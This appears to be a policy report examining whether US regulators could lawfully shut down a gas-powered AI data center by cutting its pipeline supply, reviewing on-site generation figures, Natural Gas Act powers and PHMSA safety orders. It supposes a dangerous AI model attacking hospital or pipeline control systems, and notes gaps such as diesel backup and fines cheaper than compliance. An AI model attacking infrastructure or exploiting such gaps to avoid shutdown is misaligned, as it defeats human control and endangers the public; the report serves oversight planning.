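# Stopping an AI Campus by Cutting Its Natural Gas Supply

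## How an AI campus runs on its own gas

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of processors that train AI models and run them for users. The largest ones use as much electricity as a city. Most get their power from the public grid, but since 2024 a growing number of American developers have run the computers from on-site power plants that burn natural gas delivered by pipeline. The industry calls this behind-the-meter generation, meaning power made on or beside a customer's site and used there without passing through the utility's meter.

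A government might one day want to stop such a campus, for example because a model running there has become dangerous or because its operator has defied a court. Telling the electric utility to disconnect the campus would not be enough if it has its own plant, because it can keep running as long as it has fuel. That fuel normally arrives through a pipe that a company owns and a regulator oversees. The government would therefore need to know whether it could lawfully have the gas shut off, and whether the computers would then stop.

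### The wait for the grid

Developers build their own plants mostly to save time. The wait for a grid connection in northern Virginia is up to seven years, according to Michael Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 report from the research firm Cleanview. In Ohio, the utility AEP refused all new data center agreements from March 2023 to July 2025 while it studied what 30 gigawatts (GW) of extra demand would do to its lines. In Texas, the queue of large customers at ERCOT, the state's grid operator, grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025.

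Developers will put up with generators that waste fuel because opening late loses them so much revenue. Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey, which Thomas calculates as $11.6 million per megawatt per year. At that price, a 300 MW site that opens two years early takes in about $7 billion in extra revenue.

The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, began trucking mobile gas generators into Memphis in June 2024 and had its first cluster of processors running by early September. Thomas estimates that the same facility would have opened in 2031 if it had waited for a grid connection in Virginia.

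Some of the campuses that followed have no grid supply. Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Virginia on eight gas turbines since September 2025, and Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that they provide all of its power. Amazon plans 35 turbines and up to 7.65 GW in Pecos County, Texas, with no link to the Texas grid at first, as Thomas reported in *Scoop* (2026). Ordering the utility to cut power would not stop a campus like that, because the utility doesn't supply it. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets ERCOT disconnect loads above 75 MW when the grid is under stress, and Thomas suspects that the law pushed more developers to generate their own power, which would let their data centers keep running after a disconnection.

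This independence is often temporary, though. Amazon says it designed the Pecos County campus to move to grid service later, and xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, already has a grid connection, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Axios also cites the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge, which counted only 12 projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that use on-site power as their main supply. To stop a campus that has both a gas plant and a substantial grid connection, a government would have to cut off both the gas and the grid power.

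### From the main line to the data hall

Gas reaches the region in a large, high-pressure transmission pipeline. A campus rarely sits directly on one, so someone builds a lateral, a branch that carries gas from the main line to one or a few customers. DiChristopher and Staines (2026), an S&P Global survey of pipeline companies' spring announcements, lists several laterals under way, including the Green Chili lateral off the Transwestern system in New Mexico and one in Pennsylvania to a converted coal plant that will serve data centers. Smaller sites may instead take gas from the local utility's existing network. One Gas, a utility, plans to supply a data center in Oklahoma this way.

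A metering and pressure-reducing station sits at or near the point where the lateral meets the site. Meters record how much gas the customer takes, and regulators lower the pressure to what the plant can use. The gas then goes through fuel conditioning. Filters and separators remove dust and droplets, and a heater warms the gas, because gas cools as its pressure falls and its heavier parts can condense. Turbines need fuel at several hundred pounds per square inch because it has to enter a chamber already full of compressed air, so a site on a low-pressure line needs a compressor to raise the pressure. Fuel cells need much less pressure but cleaner gas, because sulfur ruins them and utilities add sulfur compounds to gas to give it a smell.

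The generator turns the gas into electricity, which transformers and switchgear carry to the data hall. Most of the large sites put batteries between the generator and the data hall because the load from a training run can jump or collapse faster than any engine can adjust, while a battery responds in milliseconds. According to Thomas, the batteries planned for a Meta data center in Bowling Green, Ohio, would deliver up to 339 MW and store 678 MWh, enough for two hours at full output.

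This chain has no stockpile. A coal plant keeps weeks of fuel on site, while a gas plant burns gas roughly as the pipe delivers it. After a valve closes, the gas left in the pipe and the charge in the batteries can keep the campus running for some time, and a site may hold a second fuel. Otherwise, the generators depend on the gas flow from hour to hour.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft. Utilities usually prefer combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat to make steam and drive a second turbine, but some of the large turbines these plants need can't be delivered until the 2030s. Data center developers mostly buy small simple-cycle turbines, which don't use the exhaust heat. Many are adapted from aircraft engines. GE Vernova's TM2500 is a 35 MW power plant on a trailer, and the company says it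 can install one in 14 days.

Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine burns gasoline. Each produces two to five megawatts, so a large campus needs hundreds. Texas has permitted 620 of them, totaling 2,582 MW, for Stargate Frontier, a Shackelford County site in the data center program of OpenAI and its partners (Cleanview, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). Anthropic has agreed to pay Caterpillar $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of generators, and according to Bryce's *Anthropic Goes Otto*, all of them will be spark-ignition engines. These engines start in under ten seconds. They are less efficient than combined-cycle plants, but a large modern engine is often more efficient than the small simple-cycle turbines that data centers have been buying. Jenny Martos, who runs the gas plant tracker at Global Energy Monitor, was therefore too general when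 she told the environmental news site Grist that engines are less efficient than turbines.

Fuel cells generate electricity from gas without burning it. In a solid oxide cell, the kind Bloom Energy makes, gas passes over a hot ceramic layer and reacts with oxygen from the air, which drives a current. Oracle and its partner chose up to 2.45 GW of these cells for Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus in New Mexico, in place of the gas turbines and diesel generators in the earlier plan. They switched partly because residents objected to the fumes.

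The differences between generators matter less in a gas cut than one might expect. Developers like small units because a campus with twenty 20 MW units is protected against the breakdown of any one, while a campus with a single 400 MW machine is not. But all twenty run on the same gas, and if it comes through one pipe, the spare units don't help when that pipe runs empty. The type of machine matters more once the gas stops, because some turbines can switch to diesel, while spark-ignition gas engines and Bloom cells cannot.

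### How much gas a gigawatt burns

The heat rate of a generator is the fuel energy that it needs for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour contains 3,412 British thermal units (Btu), and a simple-cycle turbine needs roughly 9,500 Btu of gas to make one, so about 36% of the fuel's energy ends up as electricity. The rest follows by multiplication:

- One gigawatt for one hour is 1,000,000 kilowatt-hours. At 9,500 Btu each, that takes 9,500 million Btu, or 9,500 MMBtu in the gas industry's notation.
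- Over 24 hours it comes to 228,000 MMBtu, or about 0.22 billion cubic feet, since a cubic foot of pipeline gas holds slightly more than 1,000 Btu.
- A 360 MW plant, the size of the ten turbines now at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, burns about 3,420 MMBtu an hour.

These figures assume that every unit runs at full load. A plant with spare units never runs all of them at once, and more efficient units burn less gas. At 8,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, generating one gigawatt takes 192,000 MMBtu a day.

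The same calculation can also convert a gas volume into generating capacity, which is useful because pipeline companies announce volumes more readily than they name customers. DiChristopher and Staines report that Energy Transfer will carry 150 million cubic feet a day to Nexus Hubbard, a campus in central Texas. That is enough for nearly 0.7 GW of simple-cycle turbines. One Gas's 20 million cubic feet a day for the Oklahoma data center would run about 90 MW.

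### Firm and interruptible service

The Energy Transfer contract is for firm transportation. A firm customer reserves part of the pipeline's capacity and pays for it whether or not it ships gas. In return, the pipeline company must carry the customer's gas every day, up to the contracted volume, unless an emergency or another event beyond its control prevents it. Interruptible service is cheaper and uses whatever capacity firm customers leave idle. Interruptible customers lose their gas when firm customers need that capacity, such as on a freezing morning. A campus that relies on its own gas turbines for power therefore has good reason to pay for firm service.

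Whether a campus has firm or interruptible service affects how hard it would be to cut off its gas. An interruptible customer has agreed to go without gas when the pipeline is full, but not when an official wants its computers shut down. A firm customer has agreed to neither, so a pipeline company would want a legal order before closing the valve, because closing it on its own initiative would risk a claim for breach of contract.

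Transportation is also separate from the gas itself, which the campus often buys from another company. Persuading that company to stop supplying the campus may achieve little if the campus still holds its space in the pipeline, because it can ship gas from another seller.

### How much of this exists

Announcements run far ahead of plants. Thomas's June report found 59 data centers with plans for about 90 GW of their own generation, up from 46 sites and 56 GW in February, when Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* first appeared. By status, the June total breaks down like this:

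| Status in June 2026 | Sites | Capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 |

Of the 1,990 MW in operation, xAI had 1,498 MW, about three quarters, at its sites in Memphis and in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi. Abilene had 360 MW and the Vantage site in Virginia had 132 MW. A gas cut was therefore a realistic option against a handful of places in mid-2026.

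In October Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Operating capacity has exceeded the 2.8 to 3.2 GW that Thomas had expected by the end of the year. A month later Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gave even higher figures, which it attributed to Cleanview: 4.9 GW operating, 15.8 GW under construction and over 115 GW planned.

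The construction figures are inconsistent, since four times 1,094 MW is 4.4 GW, far below 15.8 GW. The definition probably changed, because the June report also gives a figure of about 7.8 GW "under construction", which counts campuses where the data halls are being built but the generators may not have arrived. It seems safe to say that between 4 and 5 GW was running by the autumn, but the 15.8 GW figure is less certain.

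Beyond that, forecasts vary widely. S&P's analysts expect on-site plants to serve 22 to 32 GW of North American data center demand by 2030 (DiChristopher and Staines). The research firm SemiAnalysis expects them to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that much of the promised capacity will never be built, and some of it does look doubtful. Fermi America says on its website that its giant Texas project is under construction, but Cleanview's satellite images showed no noticeable work there for months. Even so, the low end of S&P's range is more than four times the on-site capacity running in the autumn of 2026.

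### What would count as success

In the rest of this report, a gas cut succeeds only if it stops the computing, is lawful, takes effect within the time available and does not deprive other gas users of gas.

Shutting down a campus's gas turbines does not necessarily stop its computers. In July 2026, an off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours but kept its computers powered with diesel generators, Axios reports. If the computers do stop, the interruption may be brief. Operators save the state of a training run at intervals, so it can resume from the last save once the gas returns.

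A lawful order to cut the gas has to come from a body with authority over that particular pipe and has to bind the company that runs it, whose staff would then close the valve. The time available depends on the reason for the cut. A permit dispute can wait months for a hearing, but a model that is attacking other computer systems leaves hours at best.

Whether other users lose their gas depends on where the campus joins the network. Closing a lateral that serves only the campus doesn't directly affect anyone else. But the pipeline company Williams built its Aristotle line in Ohio to feed several data center power plants, with spare capacity for later ones, so closing it to stop one campus would cut off the others too. Where a data center draws on a local utility's network, as in Oklahoma, the gas has to be shut off at the data center's own connection, because the pipes upstream also supply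 homes.

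## What FERC can order

If an interstate pipeline supplies the campus, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a five-member body in Washington, regulates that pipeline and usually any laterals it owns. Local gas utilities and most pipelines that stay within one state answer mainly to state regulators.

FERC's powers come from the Natural Gas Act of 1938. Congress passed the act in response to unfair business practices and market abuses in the gas industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Natural Gas Act* (2026). Congress wanted to protect customers from pipeline companies, so most of the act helps customers keep their gas. Nothing in it expressly lets FERC cut off a customer because of how it uses the gas. A government that wanted FERC to stop a campus would have to justify the cutoff under a power that Congress wrote for another purpose.

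### Rates and practices

Every interstate pipeline files a public tariff with FERC that sets out its rates and rules of service. Sections 4 and 5 of the act let FERC police those terms, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission v. Louisiana Power & Light Co* (1972), a case about gas rationing, quotes both. Under section 4, a pipeline may not "subject any person to any undue prejudice or disadvantage". Under section 5, FERC can hold a hearing on any rate, practice or contract, and it replaces any it finds "unjust, unreasonable, unduly discriminatory, or preferential" with a reasonable one.

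To stop a campus under section 5 of the Natural Gas Act, FERC would have to find that carrying gas to it is an unjust or unreasonable practice. That standard is broad, and FERC can open a case on its own or on a complaint from a state or city. But section 5 is for correcting the terms of service, and Congress wrote a separate provision, with its own test, for ending service.

The Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *NAACP v. FPC* makes the argument harder still. Civil rights groups wanted FERC's predecessor, the Federal Power Commission, to ban job discrimination by the companies it regulated. The Court held that "public interest" in the act refers mainly to plentiful supplies of gas at reasonable prices, and doesn't authorize the commission to promote the general welfare. A dangerous AI model on a customer's computers has little to do with gas supplies or prices, unless the model is attacking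 the gas system.

Section 5 cases are also slow. The Supreme Court, quoting an earlier opinion of its own, called the delay "nigh interminable", but added that the commission can issue interim orders in an emergency while the hearing goes on.

Section 4 is faster. A pipeline files a change to its tariff, and the change normally takes effect after 30 days. FERC can suspend the change for up to five months, or waive the 30 days for good cause and hold the hearing later. In principle, a pipeline could file a rule for stopping service to a dangerous customer and FERC could let it take effect the same day. The pipeline would have to be willing to file the rule, and the rule would still have to comply with the ban on undue discrimination.

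### Certificates and ordered connections

Section 7 of the Natural Gas Act (*Construction, extension, or abandonment of facilities* in the U.S. Code) covers the start and end of gas service. Under 7(a), FERC can order a pipeline to extend its system or to "establish physical connection" with a local gas distributor, but it has no matching power to order a disconnection.

Under section 7(c), a pipeline company needs a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" before it builds or operates a line. In an emergency, FERC can issue a temporary certificate without a hearing, but only "to assure maintenance of adequate service or to serve particular customers", so this power, too, is for keeping gas flowing.

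FERC can, however, refuse a certificate, and it can consider how the gas will be used. FindLaw summarizes a 1961 case in which a New York City utility had bought gas in Texas to burn under its own boilers. The pipeline's application met all the usual tests, but the Federal Power Commission rejected it, partly because it doubted that boilers were a desirable use for the gas. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal. FERC might treat a proposed AI campus the same way, but the precedent concerns service that hasn't started.

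FERC can also attach to a certificate "such reasonable terms and conditions as the public convenience and necessity may require". When it certificates a new lateral, it could try to require the pipeline to stop deliveries whenever a named authority orders it to. The pipeline and the campus would then know about the condition before they signed a contract. FERC doesn't appear to have tried this, and a campus operator would probably cite the 1976 decision against it. The condition also wouldn't affect campuses that already have their gas.

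### Permission to abandon service

A pipeline can't stop serving a customer on its own. Section 7(b) forbids it to abandon its facilities, or any service it provides with them, without "the permission and approval of the Commission first had and obtained, after due hearing". To approve, FERC must find either that the gas supply has run too low to justify continuing or that "the present or future public convenience or necessity permit such abandonment".

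The rule covers pipelines that only carry gas owned by others, and many campuses get their gas this way. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United Gas Pipe Line Co. v. Fed. Power Comm'n* (1966) that transporting gas is itself a service under section 7(b), and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., cited that holding in 2024.

A campus shut-off would have to rely on public convenience or necessity, since there is plenty of gas, and that standard leaves FERC some room for judgment. But 7(b) lets FERC permit a pipeline to stop service, and nothing in its text lets FERC force an unwilling pipeline to stop. The hearing would also take far too long if the campus had to stop within hours.

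### Enforcement

Section 16 broadly authorizes FERC "to perform any and all acts" and to issue the orders it finds "necessary or appropriate to carry out the provisions of this Act". Because those acts and orders must carry out the act's provisions, Section 16 only helps FERC use the powers it has elsewhere in the act. FERC would still need one that covers cutting the campus's gas supply.

Section 20 lets FERC ask a federal district court for an injunction against a company that is violating the act or a FERC order, or is about to. FERC can also impose civil penalties of more than $1 million a day for each violation. If a pipeline were supplying a campus through a lateral that lacked a required certificate, FERC could order the pipeline to stop and ask a court to enforce the order. This is the clearest case in which FERC could cut off a campus over the objections of both the operator and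 the pipeline.

A pipeline company with a valid certificate and a lawful contract isn't violating anything by delivering gas, however dangerous the customer may be. But if it cut off the gas without FERC's permission, it might be violating section 7(b), and FERC could ask a court to order it to resume deliveries.

### Cuts that a pipeline can make under its tariff

Pipelines can reduce deliveries without asking FERC each time, under rules already in their tariffs. The most familiar kind of reduction is curtailment, in which a pipeline that lacks the gas or capacity to serve everyone cuts deliveries to some customers in a set order of priority. Most tariffs now require the pipeline to cut interruptible customers first and then divide the remaining capacity among firm customers in proportion to their contracts. That formula wouldn't let a pipeline cut one firm customer to zero while the others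 received their full volume.

When pressure is drifting out of its safe range, a pipeline company may issue an operational flow order, for example telling customers to take no more gas than they put in or to take it at a steady hourly rate. Customers that disobey pay penalties. FERC requires each tariff to state when such orders begin and end. A campus with erratic demand might well receive one, but it could comply and keep running.

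Force majeure excuses a pipeline company that can't deliver gas because of an event beyond its control, such as a hurricane or a ruptured line. Tariffs commonly count court and government agency orders as force majeure, so a binding shut-off order might excuse the company. An informal request would not, because the company can refuse it. Even when force majeure applies, FERC requires the company to credit firm customers for part of the fee they pay to reserve capacity. If the company could have avoided the interruption, it must credit the whole fee.

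A cooperative pipeline would have trouble inventing a capacity problem on a lateral that serves only one campus, because no other customer is competing for the space. Pipelines also have to post their available capacity publicly, so the campus could check the claim.

### The United Gas curtailment

The Federal Power Commission allowed United Gas Pipe Line to make large cuts in gas deliveries in the early 1970s. United supplied customers from Texas to Massachusetts and had promised them about 6 billion cubic feet on a peak winter day. In 1970 it expected to fall at least 20% short on peak days.

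United proposed to cut gas according to its use. Industrial gas would be cut first, including gas burned to make electricity for industry, then gas for power plants serving households, and finally gas used directly in homes. A campus that burns gas to run its own computers looks most like the first group. Congress later added priorities for essential farm and industrial process uses in the *Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978*, but electricity for a data center doesn't fit easily into either category.

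The electric utility Louisiana Power & Light, which bought gas from United for two power plants, sued in March 1971. It argued that the cuts broke its contracts and that the commission had no authority over gas sold directly to the company that burns it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the utility in June 1972. It held that the commission couldn't set the price of such sales but could decide how much gas a pipeline delivers, because that is part of regulating transportation. The justices were also concerned that if direct customers were exempt, the homes, schools and hospitals that bought through local utilities could lose up to 1.5 billion cubic feet on a cold day, when they could spare only about 0.56 billion without serious harm.

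The cuts began long before the legal argument ended. United filed its first plan in October 1970, and all but one of its customers accepted a modified version for that winter. The commission issued an interim decision in October 1971, and a revised plan took full effect on November 2, about 13 months after the first filing. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, noted in *Louisiana Power & Light Company v. Federal Power Commission* that the commission still hadn't given final approval to any of the plans in 1973. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Alabama Gas Corp. v. Federal Power Comm'n* (1973) records that the same court upheld cuts designed by the pipeline company even though the commission hadn't finished its review.

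A federal regulator can approve cuts to power plants, override their contracts and hold hearings afterward. It did all three to ration scarce gas, under a plan that applied to whole classes of customers. Shutting off a campus would single out one customer when the pipeline had enough gas for everyone.

### Whether a pipeline could stop on request

An official could try to avoid FERC by asking the pipeline company to close the valve voluntarily. The company might well want to help, but its lawyers would first raise the abandonment rule, which requires FERC's approval before a pipeline company abandons service.

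Its best reply is that a temporary stop isn't an abandonment. The Supreme Court's 1972 decision gives this some support, because it approved curtailment under section 4 without deciding whether section 7 also applied. But United had a real shortage and a plan on file with the commission. A pipeline that closed the valve indefinitely on a customer with gas to ship and a paid-up contract would have neither. FERC's rules give advance permission to end most transportation when the contract runs out, although many long-term firm customers have a right to renew. Waiting for a contract to run out could take many years. DiChristopher and Staines report that Williams has agreed to provide a large data center in the Northeast with capacity on its Transco pipeline for 13 years.

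The campus would also complain of undue discrimination, since its neighbors would still have gas. The company has a better reply to this complaint, because the act forbids only "undue" prejudice and "unreasonable" differences. United's plan treated customers differently according to how they used the gas, and a campus whose model is attacking hospitals isn't in the same position as a brick factory. But FERC or a court would decide whether the difference justified the cut, probably after the company had closed the valve, and the company would have to defend a judgment about AI that it has no expertise to make.

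A pipeline that cut off the campus to oblige an official would also risk a claim for breach of contract. At the price Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, 360 MW of computing brings in about $11 million a day. A transportation contract may exclude lost profits, which would make the claim much smaller, but few companies would take that risk. Regulation would be a defense if the pipeline were following a plan the commission had approved, but not if it made the change alone. The commission stated in its 1971 order that approved tariffs "will control in all respects notwithstanding inconsistent provisions in sales contracts". The Supreme Court had decided in 1956 that a pipeline can't rewrite a contract just by filing new terms, and in 1972 it distinguished United's case because the commission had ordered pipelines facing shortages to file plans.

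An order under the President's emergency powers over gas, by contrast, comes with a contract defense written into the law.

### FERC's data center cases in 2025 and 2026

FERC doesn't appear to have ordered any pipeline to reduce or end gas deliveries to a data center in 2025 or 2026. It addressed curtailment of data centers only for electricity. In June 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for very large customers. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes the proposals that followed, including terms for cutting customers' power.

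FERC's gas cases have mostly been about building more pipelines. When it approved a large Williams expansion in the Southeast in 2026, it accepted contracts for all the new capacity as sufficient evidence of need, according to E&E News' *FERC approves construction of Southeast gas pipeline*. Under this test, FERC is unlikely to ask whether a buyer's computers are safe. In October, FERC also proposed to speed up approvals by dropping some routine air-pollution modeling, as Mondaq's *FERC Hits The Gas* reports.

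The closest case is the Green Chile lateral, a 17.8-mile pipeline that Transwestern, an Energy Transfer company, wants to build to Project Jupiter in New Mexico. It could deliver 400,000 MMBtu a day, enough to run about 1.75 GW of simple-cycle turbines or, at about 6,800 Btu per kilowatt-hour, all 2.45 GW of the more efficient fuel cells now planned for the campus. The consumer group Public Citizen told FERC that the pipeline would supply only the campus.

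Transwestern applied in January 2026 under a faster procedure for routine projects. FERC's staff objected in April because the company hadn't supplied a finding from the state's historic preservation office, an issue unrelated to AI. The company missed the deadline for fixing this, so the lateral now needs its own authorization under section 7, according to FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026).

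In October New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, argued that FERC should have counted the campus's own emissions when it assessed the pipeline. *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (KANW, 2026) reports that he compared FERC's approach to examining a car's fuel line while ignoring the exhaust. The Supreme Court's 2025 *Seven County* ruling makes his argument difficult, because it held that agencies needn't study the environmental effects of separate projects.

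The lateral was still on FERC's list of pending projects in the autumn, and Energy Transfer didn't expect it to be in service before 2027. Until FERC authorizes the lateral, it can still reject the project or attach a shut-off condition. Once the gas is flowing, FERC would need grounds to end a service it had approved.

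## What PHMSA can order under pipeline safety law

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the U.S. Department of Transportation, can order a pipeline company to stop using a pipe, and in an emergency it can do so without holding a hearing first. Congress gave it this power to prevent leaks and explosions, so PHMSA has to find a danger in the pipeline, while the danger at an AI campus would probably be in the computers.

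PHMSA has three kinds of order that might apply. A safety order takes months, but a corrective action order can take effect against a single operator the same day. An emergency order is just as fast and can cover the whole industry.

### Safety orders

A safety order is for problems that don't need immediate action, such as slow corrosion. To issue one under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Pipeline Safety Enforcement and Regulatory Procedures*, PHMSA must find a "pipeline integrity risk" (roughly, a chance that the pipe might leak or break) that threatens the public, property or the environment.

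PHMSA first sends the operator a notice, and the operator has 30 days to respond. If the operator asks for informal talks, the talks must begin within another 30 days, and the two sides then have 30 days to reach an agreement. If they don't reach one, the operator has 10 more days to request a hearing. An operator that uses every step can put off the hearing for about three months.

A safety order binds only the operator of the pipeline it covers and lasts until the operator finishes the required work. It can require inspection, testing, repair or "other appropriate action", but the rule on safety orders doesn't mention closing the line. *Pipeline Safety* (2019), PHMSA's final rule on emergency orders, explains that the agency doesn't intend safety orders for imminent hazards, so they would be of little use against a dangerous AI model.

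### Corrective action orders

PHMSA normally uses a corrective action order to shut down a pipeline. It issues these orders under section 60112 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§60112 Pipeline Facilities Hazardous to Life and Property*. PHMSA must first find that operating the pipeline "is or would be hazardous to life, property, or the environment". It can then order the operator to take corrective action, including "suspended or restricted use of the facility".

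Ordinarily, the operator has 10 days to respond to a notice. If it asks for a hearing, PHMSA should hold one within 15 days, and the official in charge should recommend a decision within five business days after that. The process takes about a month. But if waiting would probably cause serious harm, PHMSA can issue the order without prior notice and hold the hearing after the order takes effect. The order lasts until PHMSA decides that the pipeline is no longer hazardous.

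A corrective action order is therefore fast enough for most AI emergencies, if PHMSA can make the necessary finding. A government lawyer could argue that operating the lateral is "hazardous to life" because its gas powers a dangerous model. But section 60112 also lists what PHMSA must consider where relevant: the age and condition of the pipe, the material inside it, the pressure, the soil and climate, and the number of people living nearby. The list ends with "other factors the Secretary considers appropriate", but courts usually read such a phrase as covering only factors similar to those listed, and the behavior of a customer's software is very different from the condition of a pipe or the soil around it.

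A company that disobeys an order can face a fine, a federal lawsuit, and criminal prosecution. According to the agency's enforcement manual (PHMSA, 2025), inspectors can respond to a breach with a notice of probable violation, which can propose a fine. The maximum is $272,926 per violation per day, up to $2,729,245 for a related series of violations. The cap for a series is about a quarter of the $11 million that 360 MW of computing can earn in a day, so a campus that operated its own lateral might prefer to pay. The lawsuit and prosecution are harder to ignore. The Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce the order as soon as it takes effect, and anyone who willfully and knowingly violates it can go to prison for up to five years.

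### The Arizona shutdown

On August 15, 2021, Line 2000, a 30-inch gas pipeline belonging to El Paso Natural Gas, a Kinder Morgan company, ruptured near Coolidge, Arizona. The fire killed two people in a nearby home. Citing the rupture and the risk of another failure, PHMSA issued a corrective action order that barred the company from restarting the affected section without the agency's approval. The pipeline didn't return to commercial service until February 2023, about 18 months after the rupture.

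This case is good evidence that PHMSA can keep a major gas pipeline closed for a long time, even when customers want the gas. It is weaker evidence that PHMSA could quickly shut a working pipeline, because the rupture had already stopped the flow and nobody could seriously dispute that the pipe was dangerous. With an AI campus, the pipe would be sound, gas would be flowing through it, and the customer would be ready to sue.

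### Emergency orders

Before 2016, PHMSA had no quick way to deal with a danger that affected many pipeline companies at once. Congress created the emergency order to fill that gap, according to PHMSA's *Interim Final Rule Enhanced Emergency Order Procedures*. PHMSA later gave three examples of when it might use one: a natural disaster that affects many pipelines in a region, a serious flaw in pipe or equipment, and an accident that shows a common industry practice is unsafe.

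PolicyRisk's *§60117 Administrative* reproduces the current statute. Congress inserted a new subsection (b) in 2020, which moved the later subsections down a letter. Emergency orders are now in subsection (p), formerly (o), and safety orders are in (m), formerly (l). As of August 2026, PHMSA's own rule still cited (l) for safety orders, although (l) now covers grants and cooperative agreements. Officials working in a hurry could easily copy the wrong letter into an order, though that probably wouldn't invalidate it.

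To issue an emergency order, PHMSA must identify an unsafe condition or practice. The statute doesn't require a violation, so a company can't defeat the order just by showing that it followed every regulation. Pipeline trade groups had worried that PHMSA would treat a violation alone as enough to justify an order. PHMSA replied that the facts behind a suspected violation could help justify one, but that it would use other proceedings to decide whether the company had broken the rules.

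The unsafe condition or practice must also constitute or cause an "imminent hazard". This is the hardest requirement to meet in an AI emergency.

The order can restrict pipeline companies "only to the extent necessary to abate the imminent hazard". Closing a lateral that serves one campus could meet this test if the order met the other requirements. Closing a shared line such as Williams's Aristotle in Ohio would be much harder to defend if the company could instead stop deliveries at a single customer's connection.

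Finally, PHMSA has to explain in writing why a corrective action order or safety order wouldn't be enough. It must also describe how it considered the effects on public health, the economy, national security and the pipeline's ability to keep serving its customers.

PHMSA would find that explanation very difficult to write for a single campus. It can already issue a corrective action order against one operator without notice, which should be enough if the lateral is physically dangerous. If the lateral is sound, PHMSA has no pipeline hazard to describe. Its explanation would be stronger if copies of a dangerous model were running on several campuses supplied by different companies, because it would then need to act against many operators at once. But it would still have to connect the model to a hazard in the pipelines.

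An emergency order takes effect without a hearing, and an affected pipeline owner or operator can petition PHMSA to review it. If the company asks for a formal hearing, an administrative law judge must report within 25 days. PHMSA must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning its account is more likely true than not. The order lapses after 30 days if the agency hasn't decided the petition, unless PHMSA states in writing that the hazard still exists. The company can then go to federal district court, but the order stays in force while the case is pending unless PHMSA or the court suspends it.

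The 30-day limit doesn't start until someone files a petition. Only pipeline owners and operators can file one, so a campus that just buys gas can't. If the pipeline company supported the cut, the campus would need another way to challenge it in court. After a year, PHMSA must check whether the hazard still exists. If it does, the agency must begin writing a regulation, because Congress didn't want PHMSA to use emergency orders to avoid public rulemaking.

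### Whether an AI emergency is an imminent hazard

The statute defines an imminent hazard as a "condition relating to a gas or hazardous liquid pipeline facility" that creates a substantial likelihood of death, serious injury or similar harm before a formal proceeding could finish. If an AI model were breaking into hospital computers and patients were likely to die within days, the attack would clearly meet the requirements for harm and timing, but it is unclear whether it would be a condition relating to a pipeline.

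The best argument that the attack meets the statute's definition of a hazard relies on the words "relating to". In a 1992 case about airline advertising, the Supreme Court read those words to cover anything that has a connection with the subject. The lateral is clearly connected with the attack, because the model depends on its gas. PHMSA could argue that delivering gas to the campus is an unsafe practice that is causing the hazard. The definition covers threats to health and property in general and does not mention fires or explosions.

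This argument probably fails. In 1995, the Supreme Court refused to take similar words in an employee benefits law to their limit, noting that almost everything is connected to everything else in some way. If supplying fuel were enough, PHMSA could cut off any gas customer with a dangerous business, such as a chemical plant or a weapons factory. Congress wrote the pipeline safety law to protect people from the risks of pipelines and of moving gas through them. The law defines a gas pipeline facility as the property and equipment used to transport gas or to treat it along the way, which doesn't include a customer's turbines or computers.

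The Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument in 2021. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had banned many evictions during the pandemic under a law that let it take measures to stop disease from spreading, such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Court thought that controlling landlords was too different from those examples and that Congress would have clearly stated such a sweeping power if it had meant to grant it. Cutting off an AI company's fuel under a pipeline safety law looks similar. PHMSA also couldn't expect a court to defer to its reading of an unclear statute, because the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024.

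The argument is much stronger if the model is attacking pipelines. If it had broken into several pipeline companies' control systems and could push pressures beyond safe limits, the compromised controls would be an unsafe condition in those pipelines. PHMSA could also explain why a corrective action order wasn't enough, since many operators would be in danger. But the obvious first step would be to disconnect the control systems from outside networks and run the pipelines by hand. PHMSA would have to show that this hadn't worked, or wouldn't work in time, before it could justify cutting off the campus's gas.

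### A real defect on the campus lateral

If the lateral had a dangerous crack or leak, PHMSA could order the pipeline company to close it without mentioning AI. The binding order would help the company defend itself against a breach of contract claim from the campus. If the lateral were the campus's only source of gas, the turbines would run out of fuel.

But the order would have to fit the defect. Instead of closing a line, PHMSA often tells the company to lower the pressure, commonly by 20%. A campus might keep running at the lower pressure, especially if it has compressors. Even if PHMSA closed the lateral, the company might be able to replace a short section of pipe and test it within days or weeks, and PHMSA would have to lift the order once the danger was gone. In the meantime, the campus might truck in fuel, and those shipments fall under PHMSA's separate powers over hazardous cargo.

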